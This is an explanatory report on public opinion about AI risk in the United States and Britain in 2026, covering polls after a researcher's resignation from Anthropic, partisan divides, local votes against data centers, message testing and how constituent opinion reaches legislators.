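None of the changes is larger than sampling error. The margin of error on the difference is almost 5 points for Quinnipiac and around 4 for the Reuters/Ipsos question about society. The polls could therefore have missed a small rise, but they are unlikely to have missed a jump like that of 2023, when Pew's figure rose 14 points in a year. Quinnipiac's September figure, reported in Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, is especially informative because the interviews took place more than two weeks after Coxon's post, when most people had had time to hear about it.

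The best-known result from the same Quinnipiac poll doesn't show a 28-point rise in concern since YouGov's April poll, because the questions were too different. Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), compared with YouGov's 45%. But Quinnipiac asked whether future AI could pose a threat, while YouGov asked whether AI would cause the end of the human race, which is a stronger claim. YouGov also let people answer that they weren't sure, and 18% did. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion.

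The best evidence for an increase comes from YouGov's September polls. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. But that comparison covers three years, and other polls show Democrats growing more worried well before September 2026. Much of the rise among liberals probably came before the resignation, though some could have come after it.

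There is even less sign that people began to give AI more weight. In June, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Of those voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Most of them, 25% of all voters, did not put AI among their two most important issues, so only about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction did. Nobody has published results for the same question since the resignation, but few voters put AI first in polls taken around the election, which suggests that the proportion is still small.

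"Don't care" is probably too harsh for these voters. Some may have said extinction was "likely" without quite believing it, as people sometimes do when a pollster raises a dramatic possibility. Others may believe it but think no candidate can do anything about it. Theusch, the truck driver who mentioned *Terminator* to the Associated Press, said in the same interview that he had no way to control what happened with AI. A voter like him might give AI more weight if a candidate offered a credible plan.

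So far, the clearest effect of the second wave is that most adults learned that AI companies wanted to slow down. Many were already worried, and this does not show that the resignation created a new group of worried voters. It may matter later, because voters who know that AI companies themselves have asked for slower development may be harder to convince that regulation is unnecessary.

Three months is too short to show whether concern will last. The midterm campaign also falls within those three months, and candidates who talked about data centers may have kept AI on people's minds for reasons unrelated to Coxon. The first proper check will be in March 2027 and the second in September 2027.

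Several existing survey series could provide those checks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same core questions of about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, so it has two readings from before the wave. Answers to YouGov's extinction question would have to change more to be informative. YouGov usually surveys about 1,100 people, with a margin of error of 3.8 points, so concern would have to be above 50% to differ clearly from the 45% it found in April.

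### Worry in Britain

British concern about extinction also rose in the first wave. YouGov (2023) had tracked for six years which dangers Britons thought most likely to end humanity, and in 2023 the share who named AI among the top threats jumped by 10 points. The tracking began long before ChatGPT appeared, so it provides a baseline that the American extinction series lacks.

British opinion of AI was becoming more negative again before Coxon resigned. In July 2026, the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reported that adults were increasingly likely to think AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and that one in three thought AI could put their job at risk. In September, after the warnings from Anthropic, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

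This worry had not displaced older political issues by the summer. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) regularly asks adults to choose the important issues facing the country from a list. In August 2025, the most common choices were the cost of living at 87%, the National Health Service at 82% and the economy at 70% (ONS, 2025). The same three led in June 2026, at 88%, 78% and 70% (ONS, 2026). As in the United States, people in Britain became more worried about AI while prices remained the dominant issue.

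### How the parties moved apart

From 2021 until recently, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the shares were almost equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew's findings in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). The change was larger on YouGov's question about extinction, where concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but barely moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

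Conservatives worry about extinction from AI as much as they did three years ago, even though a Republican president favors fast AI development. The gap between them and liberals comes entirely from liberals becoming more worried. The share of Democrats who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment also rose, from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in September 2026, according to AP polls covered by Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

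Distrust of the president may explain part of the rise in Democrats' concern. Republicans were more worried while Joe Biden was in office, and Democrats became more worried under Trump, who has opposed a slowdown. But the polls can't separate this explanation from others that fit the timing, including the growth of data centers, the political activity of AI billionaires and the rising pessimism of young adults, who lean Democratic.

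The size of the gap between parties depends heavily on the question asked. Several polls from September 2026 reported results by party, including an Economist/YouGov poll in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and a Politico poll of 2,064 adults described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
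| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| AI development should pause (Politico) | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity (Politico) | 72% | 61% | 11 points |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico) | 17% | 17% | None |

Politico grouped people by their 2024 vote instead of by party, so its gaps aren't exactly comparable with the others. Its figures still suggest that the parties differ less over whether AI is dangerous than over what to do about it. Republicans were almost evenly divided on pausing AI development, with 44% in favor and 40% wanting it to continue, while Democrats favored a pause by 58% to 28%. CBS News reported that views about AI didn't closely follow party.

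Republicans who don't think AI is developing too fast may still have serious worries about it. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, told the Associated Press in a story published by the Los Angeles Times that people would overuse AI and become lazy, but that the speed of its development didn't bother her. A law to slow down advanced AI would not address her concern.

### Would adoption by one party help?

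Neither party has won much trust on AI. In AP-NORC's September survey, 39% of adults trusted neither, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better at handling the issue. Polls that don't offer "neither" as an answer don't measure this distrust. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, voters chose the Democrats by 51% to 46%, but many of those 51% may have been choosing the party they disliked less.

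If Democrats made AI safety a party cause, attention would probably last longer, because their candidates would raise it even in months when no researcher resigned. They already have willing voters, since three-quarters of Democrats think AI is developing too fast. Campaigning on the issue would also give people like Theusch, who feel powerless, a way to act on their worry.

But the same campaign could drive away Republicans who support action on AI risk. Only 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and that majority could disappear if they came to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. A federal AI law would then have to wait until Democrats held the presidency and had either 60 Senate seats or enough votes to change the Senate's rules, and public attention could fade before that happened.

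So far, Republican voters have not followed Trump on this, as conservatives' steady concern about extinction shows. Some prominent figures on the right are also alarmed, including Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, who appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders at a forum in Washington in September to demand a stronger response to AI. The parties might therefore compete for voters worried about AI instead of taking opposite sides. Competition would keep attention on the issue without giving either party's voters a reason to reject it, but it requires Republican candidates willing to disagree with their president.

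A partisan split would probably hurt a bill that needs 60 senators more than the extra attention would help it. In a state where Democrats hold the governor's office and both chambers of the legislature, however, they can adopt AI safety as a party issue and pass a law without Republican votes, so longer-lasting attention mostly helps.

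## Does anger about data centers and jobs extend to catastrophic risk?

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and chose limits in 40 of them. Most people who oppose data centers probably want the government to regulate AI as well. But when they explain their opposition, they talk mainly about water, noise and power bills. There is little sign so far that this anger has made them give more weight to catastrophic risks, such as humans losing control of AI.

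### What the voters decided

The count of 41 comes from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy 2026) adds six measures from earlier in the year, all of which also went against data centers, for a total of 47. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley 2026) gives the same total, with 46 limiting development.

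Some news reports put the November figure at 45. They relied on Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker that probably picked up a few extra measures because it drew on county election offices and local news as well as Ballotpedia. By its count, voters approved 44 restrictions and rejected one, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The one rejection in both counts was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters turned down an extra review of large industrial projects.

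The measures differed a lot in strength. Of the 50 that Montminy sorted, including three scheduled for December, 24 were bans or temporary pauses, nine concerned a particular project, seven changed approval or zoning rules, and 10 were advisory questions, which tell officials what residents want without binding them. Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, banned data centers outright with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Other Ohio cities banned only those using more than 25 megawatts of power, a limit aimed at the largest sites. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes a Wisconsin measure requiring voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

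Agreement bias can't explain these results. On 28 of the November ballot measures a yes vote limited data centers, and on the other 13 a yes vote allowed them. Voters said yes to 27 of the 28 and no to all 13.

The places that voted weren't typical, though, because most already had organized opponents. In September, 31 of the 38 measures then on Ballotpedia's list had come from residents' petitions. Opponents could lose even there. Residents of Clarksville, Arkansas, forced a vote on up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction, and on December 1 about 65% of roughly 1,000 voters approved the bonds. The developer had given $150,000 to local schools and opened an office in town. According to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026), Debra Hobbs, who helped put the question on the ballot, said this spending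 had helped win people over.

### Why people oppose data centers

In August 2026, survey researchers writing for The Conversation asked 1,000 American adults about building data centers in their communities. Sixty-five percent were opposed, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. When opponents explained why in their own words, 28% of the answers mentioned harm to the environment, 15% mentioned quality of life, such as noise, 13% mentioned distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% mentioned utility bills.

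About one opponent in five (13 out of 65) mentioned distrust of AI if the survey's figures are shares of all respondents, or about one in eight if they are shares of opponents only. Some of that distrust is close to the case for a safety law. One person, for example, wanted AI to be better regulated and proven safe before companies deploy it on a large scale. But the category also includes people who simply dislike the industry.

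Gallup asked a similar open question in April. Half of the opponents mentioned strain on resources such as water, energy and farmland, and about 22% mentioned quality of life, according to Fortune (2026). Andy Masley, a writer who worries about advanced AI but disputes claims about data centers' environmental impact, calculated that between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI. The range is wide because Gallup listed negative views of AI (14%) and specific concerns about it (13%) separately, and the same people may have expressed both.

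When a pollster brings up AI, people say it matters to them. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed 3,200 adults and asked how much each of five factors, including AI development, had influenced their view of a local data center. Nearly 80% of opponents said that all five had. When opponents were asked to explain their view without a list of factors, they most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment".

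The same survey asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, although 22% said they would need more than $1 million. Answers about hypothetical offers are a rough guide to behavior, but someone who opposed a data center because AI might kill everyone would have little reason to accept $10,000.

Some evidence suggests that people oppose data centers because they oppose AI itself. Fortune (2026) reported in June that only 8% of Americans know for certain that they live near a data center, so most opponents aren't reacting to noise they have heard. Pew research cited in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) found that living near an existing or planned data center has little effect on people's views. In Gallup's March survey, more people opposed a data center in their area (71%)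 than a nuclear power plant (53%). In a poll by the news outlet Heatmap, people liked an "AI data center" less than an ordinary one, although Masley points out that the AI ones are usually much bigger.

The timing suggests that anger about data centers is separate from general concern about AI. In August 2025, voters split evenly on having a data center nearby, and by May 2026, 71% were opposed. General concern about AI did not jump comparably over those months, and in Pew's surveys it has barely moved since 2023. Masley thinks the change came from years of news stories about water and electricity, some of them misleading. He admits that this explanation suits him, but it fits the dates better than a sudden fear of AI does.

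### Do warnings about extinction put people off?

If few people connect their local grievances to catastrophe, campaigners could tell them more about catastrophe or talk about something else. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend talking mainly about jobs and children instead. They argue that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and so find forecasts of very fast AI progress unrealistic, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. They concede that this reasoning comes from research on other subjects and that they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

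They did test messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the strongest and the weakest in each set as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In its simplest form, the score for a message in a test like this is

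(times picked as strongest − times picked as weakest) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,540 times. A message that people picked as strongest 1,100 times and as weakest 600 times would score (1,100 − 600) / 3,540, or about 0.14.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also scored well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of people, though it ranked fourth of six among those aged 18 to 24.

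This shows which messages people prefer, not whether any of them works. People picked one strongest and one weakest message from each set, so the scores must average about zero across all 18. Some messages would have scored below zero whether all of them or none of them had persuaded people to sign a petition. There was no control group that saw no message, and nobody had to sign anything. With only three messages per theme, one low-scoring message can pull down a theme's average, as happened with mental health.

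Two findings complicate the advice to talk about jobs. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw a political remedy, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest people. An AI-assisted attack with such weapons would be a catastrophe, so the test is stronger evidence against campaigning on extinction than against campaigning on catastrophic risk in general.

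Some critics have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. They showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risk but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more anyway. Because the experiments compared groups that saw different headlines, they are stronger evidence than a ranking of messages, though they measured concern and not action. They also didn't test whether months of anger about data centers could distract people from catastrophic risk.

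Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 gave extinction warnings a much larger audience than any message test. The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes David Shor of Blue Rose Research, who found that the importance voters gave AI rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. AI had risen from 29th early in the year to 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Gallup's open question, however, showed no change that month. Shor took his reading while the story still dominated the news, so the rise may not have lasted. It does suggest that extinction warnings can get people's attention when they come from somebody who has just quit an AI company over the risk.

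According to Zvi, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* convinced Representative Greg Casar of the danger from AI, though Trippenbach and colleagues cite the phrase in its title as the kind of warning most people will dismiss.

### Different worries, different laws

Mobilizing people about data centers or jobs might not produce a law on catastrophic risk, because each worry points to a different policy.

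| Policy | What it would change | Evidence of support |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on building data centers | Where and how fast companies can build | 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban in an October 2026 poll (Trapnell) |
| Help for displaced workers | What happens to people after AI takes their jobs | Voters would support a jobs guarantee or a basic income if AI caused widespread harm (Jain) |
| Tests of the most advanced models | Whether a company can release a dangerous system | 59% to 79% in polls that also gave the case against |

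A person can want regulation without opposing data centers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) quotes Michael Fleming, a Georgia Democrat who supports building data centers as long as the government regulates them. Julie Durham, a Republican who uses ChatGPT for daily tasks, calls data centers "necessary evils" but thinks both government and companies should regulate AI.

The two local worries, about data centers and jobs, can even conflict. In the University of Virginia survey, "jobs" was one of the words that supporters of data centers used most. A construction worker who fears that AI will put office workers out of a job may still want the building work. People can also fear job losses without wanting to stop automation. In the June poll that Jain reported, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing.

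The most useful poll result would compare support for safety laws among data center opponents with support among everyone else. If the anger extends to AI in general, opponents should want those laws more than other people do. Pollsters have mostly published the two results separately, which gives only a range for how many people hold both views. In Georgia, 61% of voters opposed more data centers and almost 70% wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. At least 61 + 70 − 100 = 31% of voters must therefore hold both views, which is about half of the opponents, but it could be all of them. Among Republicans, 47% opposed data centers and 61% wanted more regulation, so at least 8% held both views, or about one in six of the Republican opponents.

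An October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centers and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. Even if everyone who saw a high risk of extinction also opposed new data centers, they would make up at most half of the opponents. Far more Americans, 65%, saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs.

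Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). Over the same period, the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about two-thirds. The growing opposition to data centers therefore neither raised nor lowered support for regulation, though the question didn't measure how important the issue was to people.

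### A coalition or a diversion?

People who want to build a coalition need opponents of data centers to support the same bills, even if those opponents don't fear extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* compares AI with the environment, where separate concerns about air, wildlife and energy eventually produced a common political agenda. Anger over a chatbot's role in a teenager's suicide, for example, could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could also help with more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the same anger could lead only to age limits on chatbots. Common Dreams' *Elevating Data Center Activism for the 2028 Election* similarly argues that successful movements link distinct problems, so people can join for different reasons.

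Hauser (2026) argues in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* that if safety advocates really believe humanity may die, they in particular should accept policies they consider imperfect, as patients accept chemotherapy despite its side effects.

Masley replies that moratoriums would do very little for safety. Companies train the most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and when one county rejects a data center, others usually compete for it. He cites computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. The local record so far supports him. More than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. In Ohio, projects that already have permits will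 largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

His more serious worry is that a politician who supports a moratorium can look tougher on AI companies than one who wants to regulate their models. Once the moratorium passes, voters may feel that AI has been dealt with and see a bill on advanced models as an unnecessary second law. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, also thinks that companies can tolerate losing many local fights, and that the focus on buildings hides the companies' larger goal.

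However, Schneier is not an obvious ally for people worried about extinction. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, he urges organizers to campaign against concentrated corporate power and dismisses talk of superintelligence as hyperbole. A coalition would have to include people who think AI is too powerful and others who think its powers are mostly hype. These groups could agree on audits or liability more easily than on a law that assumes AI might escape human control.

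Industry could also buy off part of the coalition. An October poll reported in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) found that support for statewide moratoriums softens if companies promise to pay for the electricity they use and reduce local environmental harm. Keeping those promises would cost companies money but would not require them to test any model. Opponents who care mainly about their power bills would then have little reason to keep campaigning.

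A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tries to join the two causes. It would pause construction of large AI data centers until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). AI companies would then have a reason to want a law, since they couldn't build these centers without one. The pause would also be national, which answers part of Masley's objection. He says the main thing that could prove him wrong is a national moratorium combined with strict export controls to limit China's ability to catch up. By July the bill had gained little support in Congress. It would also give its supporters different incentives to pass the AI law, since people who want no data center nearby would lose the pause once it passed.

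## How does public opinion reach legislators?

Few members of Congress have a reliable poll of what their constituents think about AI. They rely on calls, letters, meetings, interest groups and their sense of what could hurt them at the next election. Research on other issues suggests that politicians can tell which districts support a policy more than others do, but often misjudge how many people support it, sometimes by more than 30 percentage points.

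### Guessing what voters could come to care about

David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) assumes that members of Congress care only about re-election and concludes that they would advertise themselves, claim credit for benefits to their districts, and take positions that voters like. Position taking matters most for AI, because legislators may respond to a worried public with many speeches and bills without passing a law.

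R. Douglas Arnold built on Mayhew by adding voters who aren't paying attention yet but whom someone could stir up later. According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of reading notes, people are more likely to notice a policy's effects if the effects are large, come soon after the decision and fall on people who live near one another. They are also more likely to notice if there is an instigator, someone articulate who complains in public.

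A noisy data center meets all of these conditions once a neighbor starts a petition. Loss of control over AI would be a far larger harm, but it lies in the future and would not be concentrated in any one district. The issue does have instigators, and Jacob Coxon became the best known of them when he resigned from Anthropic.

Low salience today therefore doesn't make an issue safe to ignore. Suppose a member of Congress expects that voting against AI safety tests would cost her 600 votes as things stand. She also thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a serious AI accident before the next election, after which the same vote would cost her 12,000. Her expected loss is

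0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 12,000 = 1,740 votes

More than two-thirds of the legislator's expected loss of 1,740 votes comes from an accident that probably won't happen. The average also understates her problem. If she usually wins by 5,000 votes, she could lose 1,740 and keep her seat, but there is a one-in-ten chance of an accident that would make her lose it. A colleague who puts the chance of an accident at one in a hundred would expect to lose only 714 votes and might not think much about the matter.

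The same reasoning can make members afraid to act. A challenger could later blame a strict AI law for lost jobs or for China's progress, and voters who have no view of the law today might believe the challenger.

Members can also make a decision harder to trace back to them. Arnold's examples include putting an unpopular measure inside a much larger bill, so that nobody casts a separate vote on it. Supporters of federal preemption tried this in 2025, seeking to block state AI laws through a military spending bill. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* reports two survey experiments on Arnold's idea. Legislators' policy preferences depended on whether voters could trace a policy to the people who made it, but this traceability made no difference to prospective voters. Legislators may therefore worry more about being linked to a policy than voters' answers would justify.

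### How well politicians know their constituents

*Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) is the largest study of the question. It uses 3,765 responses collected from state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. Broockman and Skovron asked each politician what percentage of people in their district would agree with certain policies, then compared the guesses with estimates of district opinion from a large national survey.

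| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Letting police question anyone they suspect is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |
| Abolishing all federal welfare programs (2012) | 9% | 32% |

Politicians overestimated how conservative their constituents were on every policy in the table. Republicans made larger errors, but even Democrats underestimated support for background checks by 32 points. The results were similar for sitting legislators, in competitive districts, and when the comparison included only people who had voted.

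The guesses were still higher where real support was higher. If support for AI safety tests were 60% in one district and 80% in another, politicians with this kind of bias might guess 40% and 60%. They would know which district supported testing more, but the politician from the first district would wrongly believe that most constituents opposed it.

Legislators may misjudge public opinion because some groups contact them more than others. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member. Gun owners who belonged to the National Rifle Association were nearly four times as likely as the general public to contact elected officials. A politician who judged opinion on guns by phone calls would give NRA members' views too much weight.

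Politicians have some reason to doubt the polls, though. In November 2016, Maine voters rejected a ballot measure on background checks, with 48% in favor, and Nevada voters passed a similar measure with just over 50%. Washington State had approved one in 2014 with 59%. All three results were far below the support found in polls, so a guess of 48% was closer to how people would vote after a campaign than to what they told pollsters. Legislators who hear that 80% of voters want AI regulated may discount the figure for the same reason.

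Congressional aides make similar errors. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of 101 senior aides from 91 offices, about one in ten of those invited. Ninety-one percent of the aides underestimated support for background checks in their state or district, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

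Aides in close races were generally no more accurate than those in safe seats, but few had much reason to worry about losing. Of the 75 aides who predicted their boss's next result, none expected a loss and half expected a win of at least 23 points.

Aides' own opinions predicted their errors better. On all five policies in the survey, aides who supported a policy estimated public support 17 to 36 points higher than aides who opposed it. Later research discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* also found that elites tend to believe the public agrees with them, but found less evidence of a general conservative bias.

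None of these studies asked about AI, and if legislators misjudge public opinion on it, the direction of the error is hard to predict. If legislators project their own views onto voters, those who want light regulation will tend to think their districts do too, and may not feel pressure from a large majority that supports safety testing. But residents who oppose data centers are well organized in many places, and a legislator who hears from them every week could overestimate how many people agree with them.

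Aides may be better at judging which issues voters care about. Few of the aides Punchbowl News polled in May 2026 expected AI to be a top issue in November, and few voters treated it as one.

### What happens when legislators see a poll

If legislators don't know what voters want, telling them should change how they vote. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested this during a 2008 special session of New Mexico's legislature. They polled 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their districts. These legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with opinion in their districts.

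The New Mexico experiment chose at random which legislators received poll results. This makes it better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of opinion with votes, because legislators who already agree with their districts will vote with them anyway. But the state has only 112 legislators, so at most 56 received the results. The experiment also covered only spending proposals in a single session. A legislator under pressure from a party leader or a large donor might have ignored the same information.

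The legislators who received the results could have told colleagues who did not, which would have made the two halves more alike and hidden some of the effect. The political scientist Alexander Coppock at first estimated that allowing for this nearly doubled the total effect. He then found a coding error and, in *Information Spillovers* (2016), withdrew the claim that legislators who heard indirectly had changed their votes. Butler and Nickerson's original finding didn't depend on that claim.

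The experiment suggests that advocates of AI regulation could get more from a good poll of one member's district than from another national poll. A sample of 150 people, about what Butler and Nickerson had for each New Mexico House district, has a margin of error of around 8 points. That is precise enough to correct a member who thinks 45% of her constituents want safety testing when 70% do. She would also want to know who paid for the poll and how they worded the question.

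### Calls, letters and visits

Congressional offices rarely poll their constituents on policy. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021), which draws on the 2016 survey and interviews with 18 senior aides, describes how staff instead enter each call, email and letter into a database, often labeled by subject and by which side the person takes. Before a vote, they can count how many people wrote for and against the bill. The counts can also influence which bills a member sponsors.

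The survey included an experiment on how much these messages matter. Aides imagined that their office had received 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill. The letters had either similar or different wording, and they came from ordinary constituents, members of a nonprofit group, or employees of a large local company.

Increasing the number of letters from 2 to 20 raised aides' likelihood of mentioning them to their boss by almost a full point on a four-point scale. Increasing it from 20 to 200 added about half as much and had no clear effect on how much the letters would influence the aides' advice. Aides gave less weight to letters that resembled one another. In interviews, they said they largely ignored form emails, and one recalled answering a constituent who did not remember writing.

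Aides judged letters differently depending on who wrote them. Sixty-two percent thought letters from a company's employees were at least somewhat representative of the district, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a nonprofit. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues had between 17 and 36 aides in each group, so the 28-point gap between employees and constituents has a margin of error of more than 20 points, and its direction is more reliable than its size.

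For AI, these results suggest that a technology company that asks its local staff to write to legislators would have more influence than a national safety group whose members send the same email. They also suggest that 20 people in one district who describe their own concerns could have disproportionate influence, particularly on a bill nobody else has written about.

5 Calls, a service that helps people phone their representatives, runs a campaign called *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*. In the autumn of 2026, the service featured about a dozen of its 52 issues, including AI regulation and a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. If callers all read from the same script, staff may discount them as they do form letters, although the experiment didn't test phone calls.

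Offices keep their tallies private, so outsiders can't tell how many people have contacted Congress about AI, what share mentioned catastrophic risk, or whether the number jumped after Coxon's resignation. According to The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT*, congressional staff use chatbots to manage messages from constituents, and most of those interviewed didn't know the rules for using them.

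### Who has influence when nobody is watching

On most issues, constituents don't write, so aides seek out opinions themselves, usually from organized groups with a stake in the bill. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* calls this "provoked petitioning". An office working on the technical details of an AI bill would naturally call AI companies, since they know the subject and have staff to answer.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business lobbying has less influence when voters are paying attention to an issue. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters followed the subject, and in each country the managers of large companies mostly got the rules they wanted. They had expertise that politicians lacked, they sat on the committees that drafted the rules, and journalists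 tended to accept their account of what was at stake. When an issue becomes prominent, as executive pay sometimes has, politicians have more to gain from siding with voters.

A single AI law can involve some issues that the public follows and others that it mostly ignores. Voters may follow the debate over whether companies must test advanced models, but hardly any will follow the debates over which models count as advanced, who chooses the tester, or what happens after a failed test. Companies could lose the public debate and still weaken the law by shaping these details.

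Legislators' limited knowledge of AI adds to the companies' advantage, because those who know little about it depend more on whoever explains it to them. More than two dozen members of Congress and governors told Axios that they didn't use AI or had barely tried it, according to Digi24's *Cine vrea să reglementeze IA în Statele Unite*. They included the chairs of the Senate's armed services and foreign relations committees. A person can understand the case for a safety law without using a chatbot, and a few members know a good deal about AI. Representative Don Beyer, who is 76, has taken a master's degree in machine learning.

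Donations may have a similar effect, though the evidence is weaker. In the 2016 survey, a random half of the aides saw four statements about people who had recently given them a new perspective on a policy. The other half saw the same four plus one about a group that had donated to their boss. Aides reported only how many statements were true, so nobody had to say directly that a donor group had influenced them. The average was 2.84 in the first group and 3.30 in the second, and the difference implies that about 45% of aides had gained a new perspective after speaking with a donor group. But the sample was so small that the true figure could be close to zero or well above half.

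Culpepper's theory assumes that companies want to be left alone, but in September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI asked for more oversight. Quiet politics may be less one-sided if rival companies want different rules, because legislators can compare their advice, but it may be as one-sided as before if the largest companies agree on rules that only they can afford to follow.

### Witnesses at hearings

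Hearings let people with no lobbying budget speak to legislators directly, though committee leaders largely decide who appears. In September 2025, three parents told a Senate subcommittee that AI chatbots had harmed their children, two of whom had died by suicide. The following month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep minors away from AI companions.

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists in the field, described larger dangers to the Senate in July 2023, as did former OpenAI staff in September 2024. They asked for protection against harm that had not happened yet, while the parents could name a child, a company and a product, which made them the kind of instigator Arnold described.

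Still, the parents' testimony may not have caused the bill. Hawley, who chaired the subcommittee, was a critic of the technology companies and may have invited the parents because he already wanted to legislate. Their testimony would then have helped him persuade colleagues and attract news coverage.

### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon draws on 247 interviews about federal health and transportation policy to explain why intense attention often produces no law. He argues that three processes develop separately: people come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political situation changes through elections, shifts in the national mood or pressure from organized groups. A policy window opens when all three favor action at the same time. It usually closes soon, so advocates need a drafted proposal and willing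 sponsors before it opens.

Congress had no agreed proposal when a wave of warnings about AI came in 2023. A bipartisan group of senators studied the subject for months and in 2024 recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that little followed.

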